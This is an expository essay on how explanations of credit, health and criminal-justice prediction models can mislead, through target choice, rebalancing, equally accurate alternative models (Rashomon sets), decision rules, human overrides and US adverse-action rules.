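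A reader would probably question such a score. But if the low-income borrowers with references had defaulted at 8% instead of 5%, income would have made no difference in the records, the score would have left it out, and probably nobody would have noticed. Testing the score on other past loans wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same officers selected those borrowers. The lender would have to make some loans to the kind of people it used to refuse and see whether they repaid.

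Treatment can distort outcomes in a similar way. One pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had given them intensive care.

### Rebalanced classes

When an outcome is rare, developers often rebalance the training data, either by dropping most of the records without the outcome or by copying the records with it. This can help an algorithm learn to recognize the rare cases, but it inflates the predicted risks. If the true base rate is $\pi$ and the rate after rebalancing is $\pi'$, the model's odds are too high by the factor

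$$k = \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Raising a base rate of 5% to 50% gives $k = 1 / (0.05/0.95) = 19$. Someone with a true risk of 5% has odds of 1 to 19, which become 1 to 1, so the model displays a risk of 50%. A true risk of 1% reads as 16%, and one of 20% reads as 83%. To correct a displayed risk $p'$, one divides its odds by $k$, which gives

$$p = \frac{p'}{p' + k(1-p')}$$

Logistic regression adds its terms on the log-odds scale, where multiplying the odds by 19 means adding $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$. The constant should therefore rise by 2.94 and the slopes should not change, provided the sample is large, the model has the right form, and the choice of records to drop or copy depended only on the outcome. A penalty on large weights can also change the slopes. For a points score, the points can stay the same, but the table that converts them into risks needs correcting.

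An explanation in percentage points will be wrong even if the slopes are unchanged. Suppose a missed payment adds 1 to the log-odds and raises an applicant's true risk from 5% to 12.5%. The uncorrected model shows a rise from 50% to 73% for the same applicant, so the lender would tell the applicant that the missed payment added 23 points when it added 7.5.

Rebalancing can also change a decision tree's labels. If each branch takes the label of the majority of its rebalanced training records, the tree will predict default for any group whose true default rate is above 5%. This has the same effect as deciding that a missed default is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The builders of the heart-attack tree chose such a ratio deliberately, 8 to 3, but a developer who rebalances out of habit may not realize that it implies one. The inflated risks don't show in a model's AUC, because multiplying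 everyone's odds by 19 doesn't change their ranking.

### Cost as a substitute for need

Many US health systems have care-management programs, which give patients with complex needs extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose patients for them. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) could study how one widely used tool worked because they had its inputs, scores and target, as well as the patients' later health.

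The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The tool calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

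Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs pointed the same way, with higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more severe kidney failure. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by repeatedly replacing the healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. (The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, so a real predictive model would probably not achieve as much.)

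The cause was the tool's target, total medical costs in the coming year. The tool predicted these costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for instance, Black patients went on to cost 5,147 dollars and White patients 4,995. But Black patients cost an average of 1,801 dollars a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several likely reasons, including difficulty getting to a doctor, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, an accurate prediction of cost will understate the needs of patients who receive less care than they should.

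To see how much the choice of target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same inputs to predict total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of active chronic conditions. Among patients scored at or above the 97th percentile, the share who were Black was 14.1% with the total-cost model and 26.7% with the chronic-conditions model. The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients. Its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model. Otherwise the models performed similarly.

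Doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and choosing those with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions would have made it 26.9%.

### Why a readable cost model would not have helped

Suppose the hospital had instead used a points score, with 3 points for a hospital stay in the past year, 2 for diabetes, and 4 for medical costs above 10,000 dollars. The hospital could say that a patient with diabetes who rarely sees a doctor scored 2 because they had diabetes but no hospital stay and low costs. This explanation would be correct, and changing any of these entries would change the score as the explanation implies. A doctor who mistook the score for a measure of illness would still conclude that the patient was doing fairly well.

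The doctor couldn't see the problem from the score itself, because its items don't include the target. The items all seem relevant to health, and race is not among them. Selbst and Barocas argue that people rely on intuition, usually without acknowledging it, to judge from a model's description whether the model is justified. They worry mostly about rules too strange to judge by intuition. In this case the rules make sense, so people relying on intuition would approve a model with the wrong target.

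Removing past costs from the list wouldn't solve the problem, because the algorithm would still set the points for every other item to predict spending. Diabetes would get points according to how much insurers pay for people with diabetes, and a dangerous illness that is cheap to treat would get very few.

Even researchers often mistake a description of a model for a description of the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 business papers that used the post-hoc methods SHAP or LIME and found that 42% presented the results as facts about the data. Those papers explained opaque models, but a shorter or clearer model would not prevent the same mistake.

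A clearer name for the score would prevent some of this confusion. If the hospital's screen had shown "expected medical spending next year" instead of a risk score, doctors would have had a reason to ask whether spending was what they cared about. Predicting cost had some justification, since the programs are partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries used the accuracy of cost predictions to compare ten such tools. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that the programs work mainly by preventing medical crises, which makes avoidable costs or chronic conditions a more suitable target. Their own measure, a count of chronic conditions, includes only those that a doctor has diagnosed, so it may also understate the needs of people who get less care. The laboratory results still suggest that the gap in health was real.

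## Many equally accurate models, one reported explanation

Even after a developer has chosen the target, the records and the features, many models will usually predict about equally well. The developer keeps one, and outsiders see only its explanation. If another model with a different explanation would have predicted just as well, the reported explanation depends partly on how the developer chose between them.

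### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the 1950 film by Akira Kurosawa in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the Rashomon set as all the models of a given kind that are nearly as good as a reference model:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f_{\text{ref}}) + \epsilon \,\}$$

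Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models, such as all points scores with at most five items, and $L(f)$ is the expected loss of model $f$, a measure of its prediction errors. The reference model is $f_{\text{ref}}$, and the tolerance is $\epsilon$. If the reference model misclassifies 20% of cases and the tolerance is 1 percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that misclassifies at most 21%. *Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2019) uses a relative tolerance instead, so a tolerance of 1% would allow an error of up to 20.2%.

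*VAR* (2025), a paper on visualizing Rashomon sets, points out that noisy data lead to large sets, and that a finite amount of data inevitably leaves several models that nobody can tell apart by performance. Advocates of interpretable models have reason to welcome large sets, which are more likely to contain a model that people can read. But the larger the set, the less the data determine which explanation people will read.

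To test a stated reason by rebuilding the pipeline, someone has to decide which alternative choices were defensible. The Rashomon set also provides an explicit criterion for this, such as every model within 1% of the best, although someone still has to choose the 1%.

### Two features that are always equal

The simplest example needs only two features. Suppose a bank charges a fee for every missed payment, so that in a lender's records the number of missed payments, $a$, always equals the number of late fees, $b$. The lender could use any of these scores:

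| Score | Total for 3 missed payments and 3 fees | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| $2a$ | 6 | 6 points for missed payments |
| $2b$ | 6 | 6 points for late fees |
| $a + b$ | 6 | 3 points for missed payments, 3 for late fees |

The three scores give every past customer the same total, so they are equally accurate, and each explanation is true of its own score. The score $wa + (2-w)b$ gives the same totals for any $w$, so there are infinitely many others. With $w = 3$ the score is $3a - b$, and a reader would conclude that late fees lower the risk.

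Testing the scores on past customers can't show which is right. The choice of score affects decisions only when the two features differ. If the bank waives two of a new customer's three fees, the first three scores give that customer 6, 2 and 4 points.

Developers rarely make this choice by hand; a penalty on large weights usually determines it. The lasso, described earlier, penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, while ridge regression penalizes the sum of their squares.

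| Score | Lasso penalty | Ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $2a$ | 2 | 4 |
| $2b$ | 2 | 4 |
| $a + b$ | 2 | 2 |
| $3a - b$ | 4 | 10 |

Ridge regression therefore chooses $a + b$, and the lender gives two reasons. The lasso rejects $3a - b$ but has no preference among the other three, so the outcome depends on how the software works. A common algorithm starts with all weights at zero and adjusts them one at a time, which gives the whole weight to whichever of the two features comes first. The order of the columns in the lender's file then determines whether applicants hear about missed payments or late fees. (Both penalties also shrink the total weight slightly below 2, but this doesn't affect the comparison.)

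Software often lets developers mix the lasso and ridge penalties. Any amount of ridge penalty breaks the tie in favor of $a + b$, so changing the setting from pure lasso to 99% lasso can change the explanation from one reason to two, with almost no change in the predictions.

Changing a variable's units can also change which model a method selects. If the lender records late fees as an amount of money, at 10 per fee, the coefficient in the score $2b$ falls from 2 points per fee to 0.2 points per unit of money. Its lasso penalty falls to 0.2, so the lasso now clearly selects late fees. Ridge regression also assigns them about 99% of the total effect. This is an extreme case of the scaling problem that Larsson and Wallin found in real data.

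Few features are exact copies of each other, but close copies behave similarly. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, that the best linear model gives each a weight of 0.5, and that its squared error is 1. If a developer drops $b$ and refits the weight of $a$, the error rises by

$$0.25\,(1 - \rho^2)$$

This is 25% when the features are unrelated, 4.75% when their correlation is 0.9, and 0.5% when it is 0.99. With a tolerance of 1%, the Rashomon set includes a model without $b$ only if the correlation is at least about 0.98.

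### Additive models that contradict each other

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, tested how much the fitting algorithm matters for a readable type of model. They used ten datasets from health care, finance, retail and criminal justice, with between 457 and 284,807 records each. All the algorithms produce a sum of curves, but they build the curves differently:

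- Splines produce smooth curves.
- FLAM, a relative of the lasso, favors flat stretches with few jumps.
- The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) builds curves from many small trees and works through the features in turn, so that each gets a chance to explain the outcome.
- EBM-BF, a variant that Chang and colleagues created for comparison, always works on whichever feature reduces the error most.

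The averages for splines, FLAM, the EBM and a similar tree method based on XGBoost were almost identical, with AUCs between 86.4% and 86.6%.

The models' explanations contradicted each other on a dataset of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, which has six features and a record of who reoffended. Splines, FLAM and EBM-BF had AUCs between 74.2% and 74.5%, a smaller difference than the variation in each model's results from one run to the next. Race had an effect in the spline and FLAM models but almost none in EBM-BF. Risk rose steeply with length of stay in the spline model but did not depend on it in FLAM.

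A court using the EBM-BF model could truthfully tell defendants that race hardly affected their scores, but with the spline model, which was about as accurate, it would have to say the opposite. Chang and colleagues explain that an algorithm that concentrates on a few features can get the information about race from correlated ones, such as zip code. So a flat curve for race doesn't show that race made no difference in the data.

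The choice of model can also affect how well it works for small groups. On the Broward County data, EBM-BF's loss was 0.5% higher than the EBM's overall but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. This is weak evidence, because there were only 31 Asian defendants and EBM-BF did better than the EBM for the 11 Native American defendants. On census income data, EBM-BF's loss was 5% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". The two models' AUCs on those data were close, at 93.0% and 92.8%, so whether they count as equally accurate depends on the measure.

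Chang and colleagues also compared the two penalties from the example above, using logistic regression. They added each model's features back one at a time, starting with the most useful, and scored how quickly the error fell. A score near 0 means a few features account for nearly all of the drop in error, and one near 50 means the features contribute about equally. Ridge scored at least as high as lasso on all ten datasets, but the averages were close, at 19.4 for ridge and 17.9 for lasso. The largest gap was on breast cancer data with 30 features, where ridge scored 13.0 and lasso scored 6.6.

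Their analysis of intensive-care data shows how hard it can be to decide which curve to believe. The EBM's curve for blood pressure has dips in the risk of death near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute these to doctors, who treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds. If they are right, the spline and FLAM curves, which don't have the dips, miss a real effect. But when Chang and colleagues created artificial outcomes for the same patients from a smooth curve, the tree-based models' curves still had a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. The algorithm can therefore produce such shapes, and a reader of the EBM's curve can't tell how much of the dips comes from the doctors.

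In these artificial data, an algorithm generally recovered the true curves best when the outcomes came from a model of its own type. With real data, nobody knows which type is right. Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs, partly because these models spread their predictions over many features and so are more likely to reveal a bias in the data. A developer who wanted the shortest explanation would see this as a drawback. The study's curves were chosen to represent its main findings, so they don't show how often two GAMs would give the same person conflicting reasons.

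### A search for accuracy alone

Developers increasingly leave these choices to automated machine learning (AutoML), software that tries many combinations of data preparation, model type and settings and keeps the most accurate. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) measured how such a search affects explanations. They took 23 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes from the OpenML collection. For each, they trained a random forest with default settings as a baseline, then ran an AutoML program that optimized only for accuracy for one hour. Afterwards they calculated SHAP values for the baseline and for the models the program produced.

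They then checked whether the baseline's most important feature was still among the top three in the models that were more accurate than the baseline. It was in the top three for all of these models in about a third of the datasets, and for almost none of them in a similar share. A developer who replaced the baseline with a more accurate model would therefore have kept the main reason for its decisions in some datasets and lost it in others, without intending either.

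In the other datasets, the explanation depended on which model the developer kept. For heart-disease data, the importance of the top three features hardly changed from model to model. Height was an important feature, but some models that were more accurate than the baseline reversed its effect. An analyst could have reported any of these as evidence that height lowers the risk of heart disease, while the baseline and other models showed a positive effect or none. A list of the most important features can therefore be stable even when the direction of a feature's effect differs between models.

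A default random forest is an easy baseline to beat, and the explanation of a model that beats it by a wide margin may differ because that model has learned something the forest missed. SHAP values also vary with the sample used to calculate them, and Sharma and colleagues used only 100 test cases. These results are for opaque models, but Chang and colleagues' curves suggest that explanations can differ between interpretable models too.

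To find out when explanations can change without reducing accuracy, Sharma and colleagues simulated data in which they controlled how much information the features shared. When two features measured nearly the same thing, as in the example of missed payments and late fees, the SHAP values could shift from one to the other without reducing accuracy. The more noise they added to the measurements, the less the values could shift. In another simulation, models could reverse the effect of a feature if other features contained the same information, but not if it was the only source of that information. Sharma and colleagues conclude that SHAP values cannot change without affecting accuracy if the features are completely independent.

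That conclusion is about right when the tolerance is zero, but a Rashomon set allows a small loss of accuracy. For a linear model with uncorrelated features, Dong and Rudin's results imply that a weight can move up or down by

$$\sqrt{\epsilon L^* / v}$$

without leaving the set, if the other weights stay at their best values. Here $L^*$ is the smallest possible loss, $\epsilon$ is the relative tolerance, and $v$ is the variance of the feature. With a loss of 1, a variance of 1 and a tolerance of 1%, the weight can move by 0.1. A feature whose best weight is 0.5 can thus have any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, so it stays important. A feature whose best weight is 0.1 can drop out entirely. Strong reasons are replaceable only if features share information, but weak reasons can come and go regardless.

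A developer could also deliberately choose a model for its convenient explanation, although Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has done this.

### How much depends on the search

A later benchmark shows that the amount of disagreement depends on the software as well as the data. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) compares the near-optimal models that two AutoML programs, AutoGluon and H2O, produced on the same 28 datasets. It measures disagreement as the share of models that leave the most common top-$k$ feature out of their own top $k$. A score of 0.6 means that even this feature is in the top $k$ of only 40% of the models.

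AutoGluon's typical score was close to 0 when the tolerance was small. H2O's scores were much higher and varied more between datasets. Woźnica and colleagues attribute this difference to how the programs build models. AutoGluon produces a larger set with many types of tree-based model, which tend to agree. H2O's set consists mostly of one type, and the rankings from models of that type can differ a lot.

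The comparison is slightly uneven because Woźnica and colleagues had to limit H2O to 20 models when it ran out of memory, and they calculated importance differently for its neural networks. Also, a score of 0 guarantees agreement about only one feature. If all the good models put income in the top three, the score is 0 even if half of them also put age there and the other half don't.

The benchmark still shows that a developer can't judge the stability of an explanation just by comparing the models that one program produces. Those models are a sample of the Rashomon set, and different programs sample it differently. With the same data, AutoGluon users would have concluded that the important features were mostly settled, while H2O users often would not have.

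H2O's models also disagreed with each other about outcomes more than the other program's did, on two measures. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose outcome would change if the developer switched to one other near-optimal model. Ambiguity is the share who would get a different outcome from at least one of those models. If three alternative models each disagree with the lender's model about a different 5 of 100 applicants, the discrepancy is 5% and the ambiguity is 15%. For those 15 applicants, the choice among good models affects the decision as well as the reason for it.

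More training data may help the models' explanations agree. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), a study of neural networks, cites earlier work in which explanations within a Rashomon set became more stable as the training data grew. It adds that how different sources of randomness in training affect this agreement "remains insufficiently understood". But more data will not distinguish missed payments from late fees if the two are always equal.

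### Reporting importance across the whole set

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici don't regard the variety of good models as a reason to give up on explanations. They propose to study the whole set instead of one member. First they measure how much a single model relies on a feature, by scrambling that feature's values across people so that they no longer carry any information:

$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{loss of } f \text{ with the feature scrambled}}{\text{loss of } f \text{ with the original data}}$$

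A value of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means scrambling the feature doubles the loss. They then find the lowest and highest values among all models in the Rashomon set, a range they call model class reliance. Developers can drop the feature without losing much accuracy if even the highest value is close to 1, but every good model has to use it if even the lowest value is large.

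In the example with two equal features, suppose the outcome is $2a$ plus noise, and $a$ and the noise each have variance 1. The model $wa + (2-w)b$ then has reliance $1 + 2w^2$ on $a$.

| Model | Reliance on missed payments | Reliance on late fees |
|---|---|---|
| $2a$ | 9 | 1 |
| $a + b$ | 3 | 3 |
| $2b$ | 1 | 9 |

If negative weights are not allowed, the range for each feature is from 1 to 9. The ranges are less misleading than any single row because they show that a good model may use either feature heavily or not at all. But someone who saw only the two ranges might think that a good model could ignore both. Dong and Rudin's variable importance cloud avoids this by keeping the values for each model together. A plot of the cloud shows that reliance on late fees rises as reliance on missed payments falls. Dong and Rudin also prove that rescaling the features doesn't change the cloud for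 linear models without a penalty, which removes at least one arbitrary influence on explanations. Ning, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning*, do something similar for SHAP values by pooling them across good models.

*Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li, 2020) reports that Dong and Rudin applied their method to recidivism data from Broward County and found that good models that relied more on race relied less on criminal history. Hancox-Li argues against presenting any one of these models as "the explanation" of patterns in the data, because race can be unimportant in that model without being unimportant in general.

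Fisher and colleagues used their range to study COMPAS, with records of 3,373 defendants. They examined how much a broad class of models that could predict a person's COMPAS score for violent reoffending could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the main factors in the score. This inference is more careful than ProPublica's, which used a single linear model, but it still assumes that at least one good model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

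The range across the set doesn't replace the explanation of the model that made the decision. If the lender used the score $2b$, an applicant who gets a fee refunded will score lower, and one who corrects only the number of missed payments will not. Knowing that good models may rely on either feature doesn't tell the applicant which entry to correct. But an applicant who wants to challenge the use of late fees would benefit from knowing that the lender could have predicted just as well using missed payments. A lender could report both the explanation of its model and the range across the set.

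The ranges can also be too wide to be useful. In simulations by Fisher and colleagues, the confidence intervals for model class reliance were typically two to four times as wide as standard ones. They were more reliable than standard intervals when linear models were used for a moderately curved relationship, but both kinds failed when the relationship was strongly curved.

### What the sets hold fixed

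Fisher and colleagues' definition of the Rashomon set covers only some of the choices made in building a pipeline, because every model in the set takes the same features as input and has its loss measured on the same data. They suggest that the set can represent the models analysts might have reached through other choices, including how they measured, processed and filtered the data. If it covered all these choices, a feature that mattered in every model of the set would also matter however developers had built the pipeline.

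In the notation used earlier, a set that covered both the preparation $p$ and the model $f$ would be

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pipe}}(\epsilon) = \{\, (p, f) : L(f \circ p) \le L(f_{\text{ref}} \circ p_{\text{ref}}) + \epsilon \,\}$$

where $f \circ p$ means preparation followed by the model. The usual Rashomon set contains only the pairs in which $p$ is the preparation that the developer actually used.

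The set of equally accurate models for one dataset can still include models based on other preparations of the data, but only if analysts could compute those models' features from the ones in the dataset. For example, a dataset with age in years allows models that use age bands, but a dataset with only age bands doesn't allow models that use age in years. Analysts can therefore cover more alternatives by starting from data that are as close as possible to the raw record.

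The usual set of equally accurate models would not help the loan applicant whose blank field the software filled with a 1, because every model receives that 1. Even if all the models agreed that missed payments matter, the applicant would still get the wrong reason.

Changing the records or the target is a bigger step than changing $p$, because it also changes how the loss is calculated. If a lender has records only of past borrowers, every model in the set can get the effect of income wrong. If a hospital defines loss as the error in predicting cost, a model trained to predict illness will probably predict cost less well and so may not qualify for the set.

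Agreement among many models is persuasive when their errors are independent. Hancox-Li explains that if two independent methods each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%, but leaves open whether the models in a Rashomon set are independent enough for this reasoning to apply. Errors from data preparation are not independent across these models. If the developer miscounted priors before training, a thousand models that agree about the importance of priors all share that mistake.

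Recent definitions mostly keep this restriction. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) defines the effect for models that share the same split into training, validation and test data. Woźnica and colleagues describe CASHomon sets, a 2026 proposal by Ewald and colleagues that covers several types of model and their settings at once. Some research does vary the preparation. Woźnica and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Cavus and Biecek on how balancing and filtering the data affect disagreement among good models.

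Sharma and colleagues say that earlier studies were limited to particular families of models and didn't cover whole pipelines. Their own search varied data preparation along with the model, so it comes closer to covering the wider set of pipelines. They acknowledge that trying every possible pipeline is usually infeasible. Their results also don't separate the effect of preparation from that of the model. Before the search began, they had already one-hot encoded the categories and removed every record with a missing value, so the search didn't vary those steps.

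## From the model's score to the decision

Even if every reasonable version of a lender's pipeline gave an applicant the same predicted risk for the same reasons, the lender would still have to decide whether to lend. The lender applies a decision rule, $d$, to the prediction, and the decision may also depend on circumstances, $c$, unrelated to the applicant.

### One prediction, two lenders

Selbst and Barocas illustrate this with lenders that could share a model. One automatically refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 50%. Another is a credit union that knows its members and has a mission to serve the community. It leaves the decision to a loan officer when the predicted risk is between 40% and 60%. If we assume the credit union decides automatically outside that range, four applicants would fare as follows.

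| Predicted risk | First lender | Credit union |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | Loan | Loan |
| 45% | Loan | Loan officer decides |
| 55% | Refusal | Loan officer decides |
| 65% | Refusal | Refusal |

Each prediction has the same explanation at both lenders. The credit union's rule is meant to be more inclusive, but only the first lender is certain to approve the applicant at 45%. If the loan officer refuses the loan, the model's explanation shows why the application went to the officer, but the reason for the refusal is what the officer saw in the application. Selbst and Barocas also imagine a lender that sends people to human review when the model can't score them with confidence. A points table wouldn't show that uncertainty.

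They acknowledge that credit doesn't usually work this way, and a cut-off of 50% would indeed be strange. If a lender gains $G$ from a repaid loan and loses $L$ on a default, lending to someone with a default risk of $q$ is profitable when

$$q < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

A cut-off of 50% suits a lender that gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a default. With a gain of 500 and a loss of 6,000, the cut-off should be 7.7%. If higher interest rates raise the gain to 1,000, it should be 14.3%. The lender would then approve an applicant with a predicted risk of 10% whom it would have refused before, although neither the applicant's file nor the model has changed.

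The same prediction can lead to different kinds of action. Selbst and Barocas describe a Chicago police list of the 400 people most likely to be involved in violent crime in a given year. The city sought funding for the list on the premise that these people would get more social services, but in the end it only targeted them for surveillance. COMPAS was designed to identify who would need more help after release, but courts now commonly use it to decide whom to detain before trial. If a fully interpretable model had produced either score, the explanation of the score would have been the same whether it led to an offer of help or to surveillance or detention.

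### A hundred places

A quota makes each person's result depend on everyone else's. Suppose a training program has 100 places a month and gives them to the applicants with the highest scores. In March a woman scores 71, and 80 people score higher, so she gets a place. She falls ill, gives it up and applies again in April with exactly the same form. This time 130 people score higher, and the program refuses her. If $s$ is her score and $s_j$ are the scores of the others, the rule (ignoring ties) is

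$$\text{accept if } \#\{\,j : s_j > s\,\} < 100$$

Her points, and anything else that could be calculated from her form and the model, are the same in both months. She succeeded in March and failed in April because 50 more people scored above 71 in April, so no list of her features can explain the different outcomes.

Her features do help explain why she missed out in April when other people didn't. If the last successful applicant that month scored 75, a certificate worth 5 points would have been enough to get her in. A useful explanation would therefore give her score, the month's cut-off and the number of places. The program can't tell her the cut-off in advance, because that depends on who applies. It also can't promise that the certificate will be enough next time. If all the unsuccessful applicants got one, the cut-off would rise, because the program would still have only 100 places.

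Mistakes in other people's files can also change her result. Suppose she had come 101st in April, and the person in 100th place had left a field blank, which the software filled with a favorable average. With the true value, that person would have scored below her, and she would have been accepted instead. An analyst who tested her refusal by changing only her own record would not find this error.

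A percentile cut-off is also a quota. The hospital that automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost could drop a patient whose health and spending hadn't changed, only because more expensive patients had joined.

### Policy rules and separate cut-offs

Many organizations also have fixed rules that override the score. Suppose the lender in the earlier example, which refuses applicants at 3 points, never lends to anyone who has been bankrupt in the past five years. A recently bankrupt applicant with little debt and no missed payments scores 0 and is still refused. The explanation of the score is no use to this applicant, but it is at least obvious that the reason for the refusal is missing.

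An applicant who is bankrupt and also has 3 points is in a worse position. The score was enough for a refusal, so the lender can cite the debt and the missed payment without saying anything false. The applicant pays off the debt, which lowers the score to 1, then applies again and is refused again. Neither reason made a difference, because the bankruptcy rule would have led to a refusal at any score.

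Some organizations might use different cut-offs for different groups. Suppose a college computes a score without using group membership, then admits people from group A with at least 60 points and people from group B with at least 55. Two applicants from different groups who both score 57 get different decisions only because of their group. The college can still truthfully say that its model ignores group membership, and anyone who reads the model can confirm it.

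A decision-maker can set separate cut-offs to correct for a fault earlier in the pipeline. A hospital that had to keep using predicted cost could select Black patients at a lower score, to allow for the lower spending on their care. Its decisions would probably match patients' needs better, but the model's explanation would account for less of each decision. In US lending, a separate cut-off by race or sex would conflict with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination on those grounds.

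### People who can overrule the score

When a person makes the final decision, nobody can read the decision rule, so researchers have to infer it from what people did with the scores they saw.

One of the best-studied cases is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, based on records the county already holds. Investigation is the default for the highest scores, and a supervisor has to approve any exception. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analyzed four years of decisions and interviewed the workers. They calculated that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and that the workers reduced it to 9%. The Associated Press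 reported in 2022 that, according to this research, workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. Workers told the researchers that they looked at each case as a whole and made allowances for what the algorithm couldn't take into account.

A fault in the county's software caused it to miscalculate some of the model's inputs, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with the correct ones. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. An explanation of the model wouldn't have revealed the fault, since the model was working correctly on the wrong inputs. The workers had other information about the case, which seems to have protected some families from the error.

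Judges' discretion can also work against defendants. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without a cash payment the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied more than a million criminal cases from before and after the law. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Two such defendants could receive the same explanation of their scores, and it wouldn't show why only one of them had to pay.

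These comparisons over time can't fully separate the effect of a score from the effects of other changes. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by randomizing whether the judge saw the results of the Public Safety Assessment, a published points score based on age and criminal history. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports early results from the trial, in which seeing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

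The score's explanation may still have been relevant in Dane County. A judge who never sees the score still sees the defendant's criminal history, so the items in the score may be among the judge's real reasons. The average effect can also be near zero if the score made the judge stricter in some cases and more lenient in others. But the trial suggests that someone who knew exactly how the score worked would still know little about how the judge used it.

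### What US lenders must explain

Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled refused applicants to specific reasons, and its implementing rule, Regulation B, requires lenders to give the principal ones. As Selbst and Barocas note, a lender can't simply tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, publishes the official commentary on this rule. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The step at which the application failed determines where those reasons must come from.

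| How the lender refused | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The score was too low | Factors in the score |
| The score was high enough, but a person refused | Factors the person reviewed, even if they were also in the score |
| The score fell in a gray band, and a person then refused | Both |
| A single factor, such as bankruptcy, meant automatic refusal | That factor |

Explaining the model is therefore enough only in the first case. The credit union would have to include the loan officer's reasons for refusing the applicant at 55%, and the lender with the bankruptcy rule would have to disclose the bankruptcy. Similarly, another law requires lenders to disclose the key factors that lowered a credit score from an outside agency, but under the CFPB commentary, this doesn't count as giving the specific reasons for the refusal.

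When the score does decide, the lender can give much less than a full account of the model. It needn't describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. Selbst and Barocas quote an old example from the legal scholar Winnie Taylor that shows how badly this can mislead. A real credit score gave 39 points to people who had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 to those who had been there for between six months and about a year and a half, and 27 to those who had been there for up to about three and a half years. They couldn't get back to 39 until they had stayed for seven and a half years. Someone who had been at an address for two years and read "length of residence" in a refusal letter would probably think they had moved too recently. In fact they would have had 12 more points if they had moved the month before. (Selbst and Barocas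 add that modern credit scores seem to be simpler.)

Lenders also have some freedom in choosing which factors to name. The commentary accepts two methods, as well as others that give similar results. A lender can name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The two methods can give different reasons, as in this invented example, where more points are better.

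| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 10 | 25 | 28 |
| Income | 20 | 32 | 45 |
| Payment history | 30 | 38 | 42 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is 15 points for length of residence when compared with the average for people who just passed, but 25 points for income when compared with the average for all applicants. The points table alone doesn't show which reason would come first in the letter, because these averages aren't part of the model.

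Taylor raised another difficulty, using an imaginary score with eight factors. If an applicant is one point short, improving any of the eight would have changed the outcome, so all eight are principal reasons. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, which leaves the lender to choose among equally good reasons.

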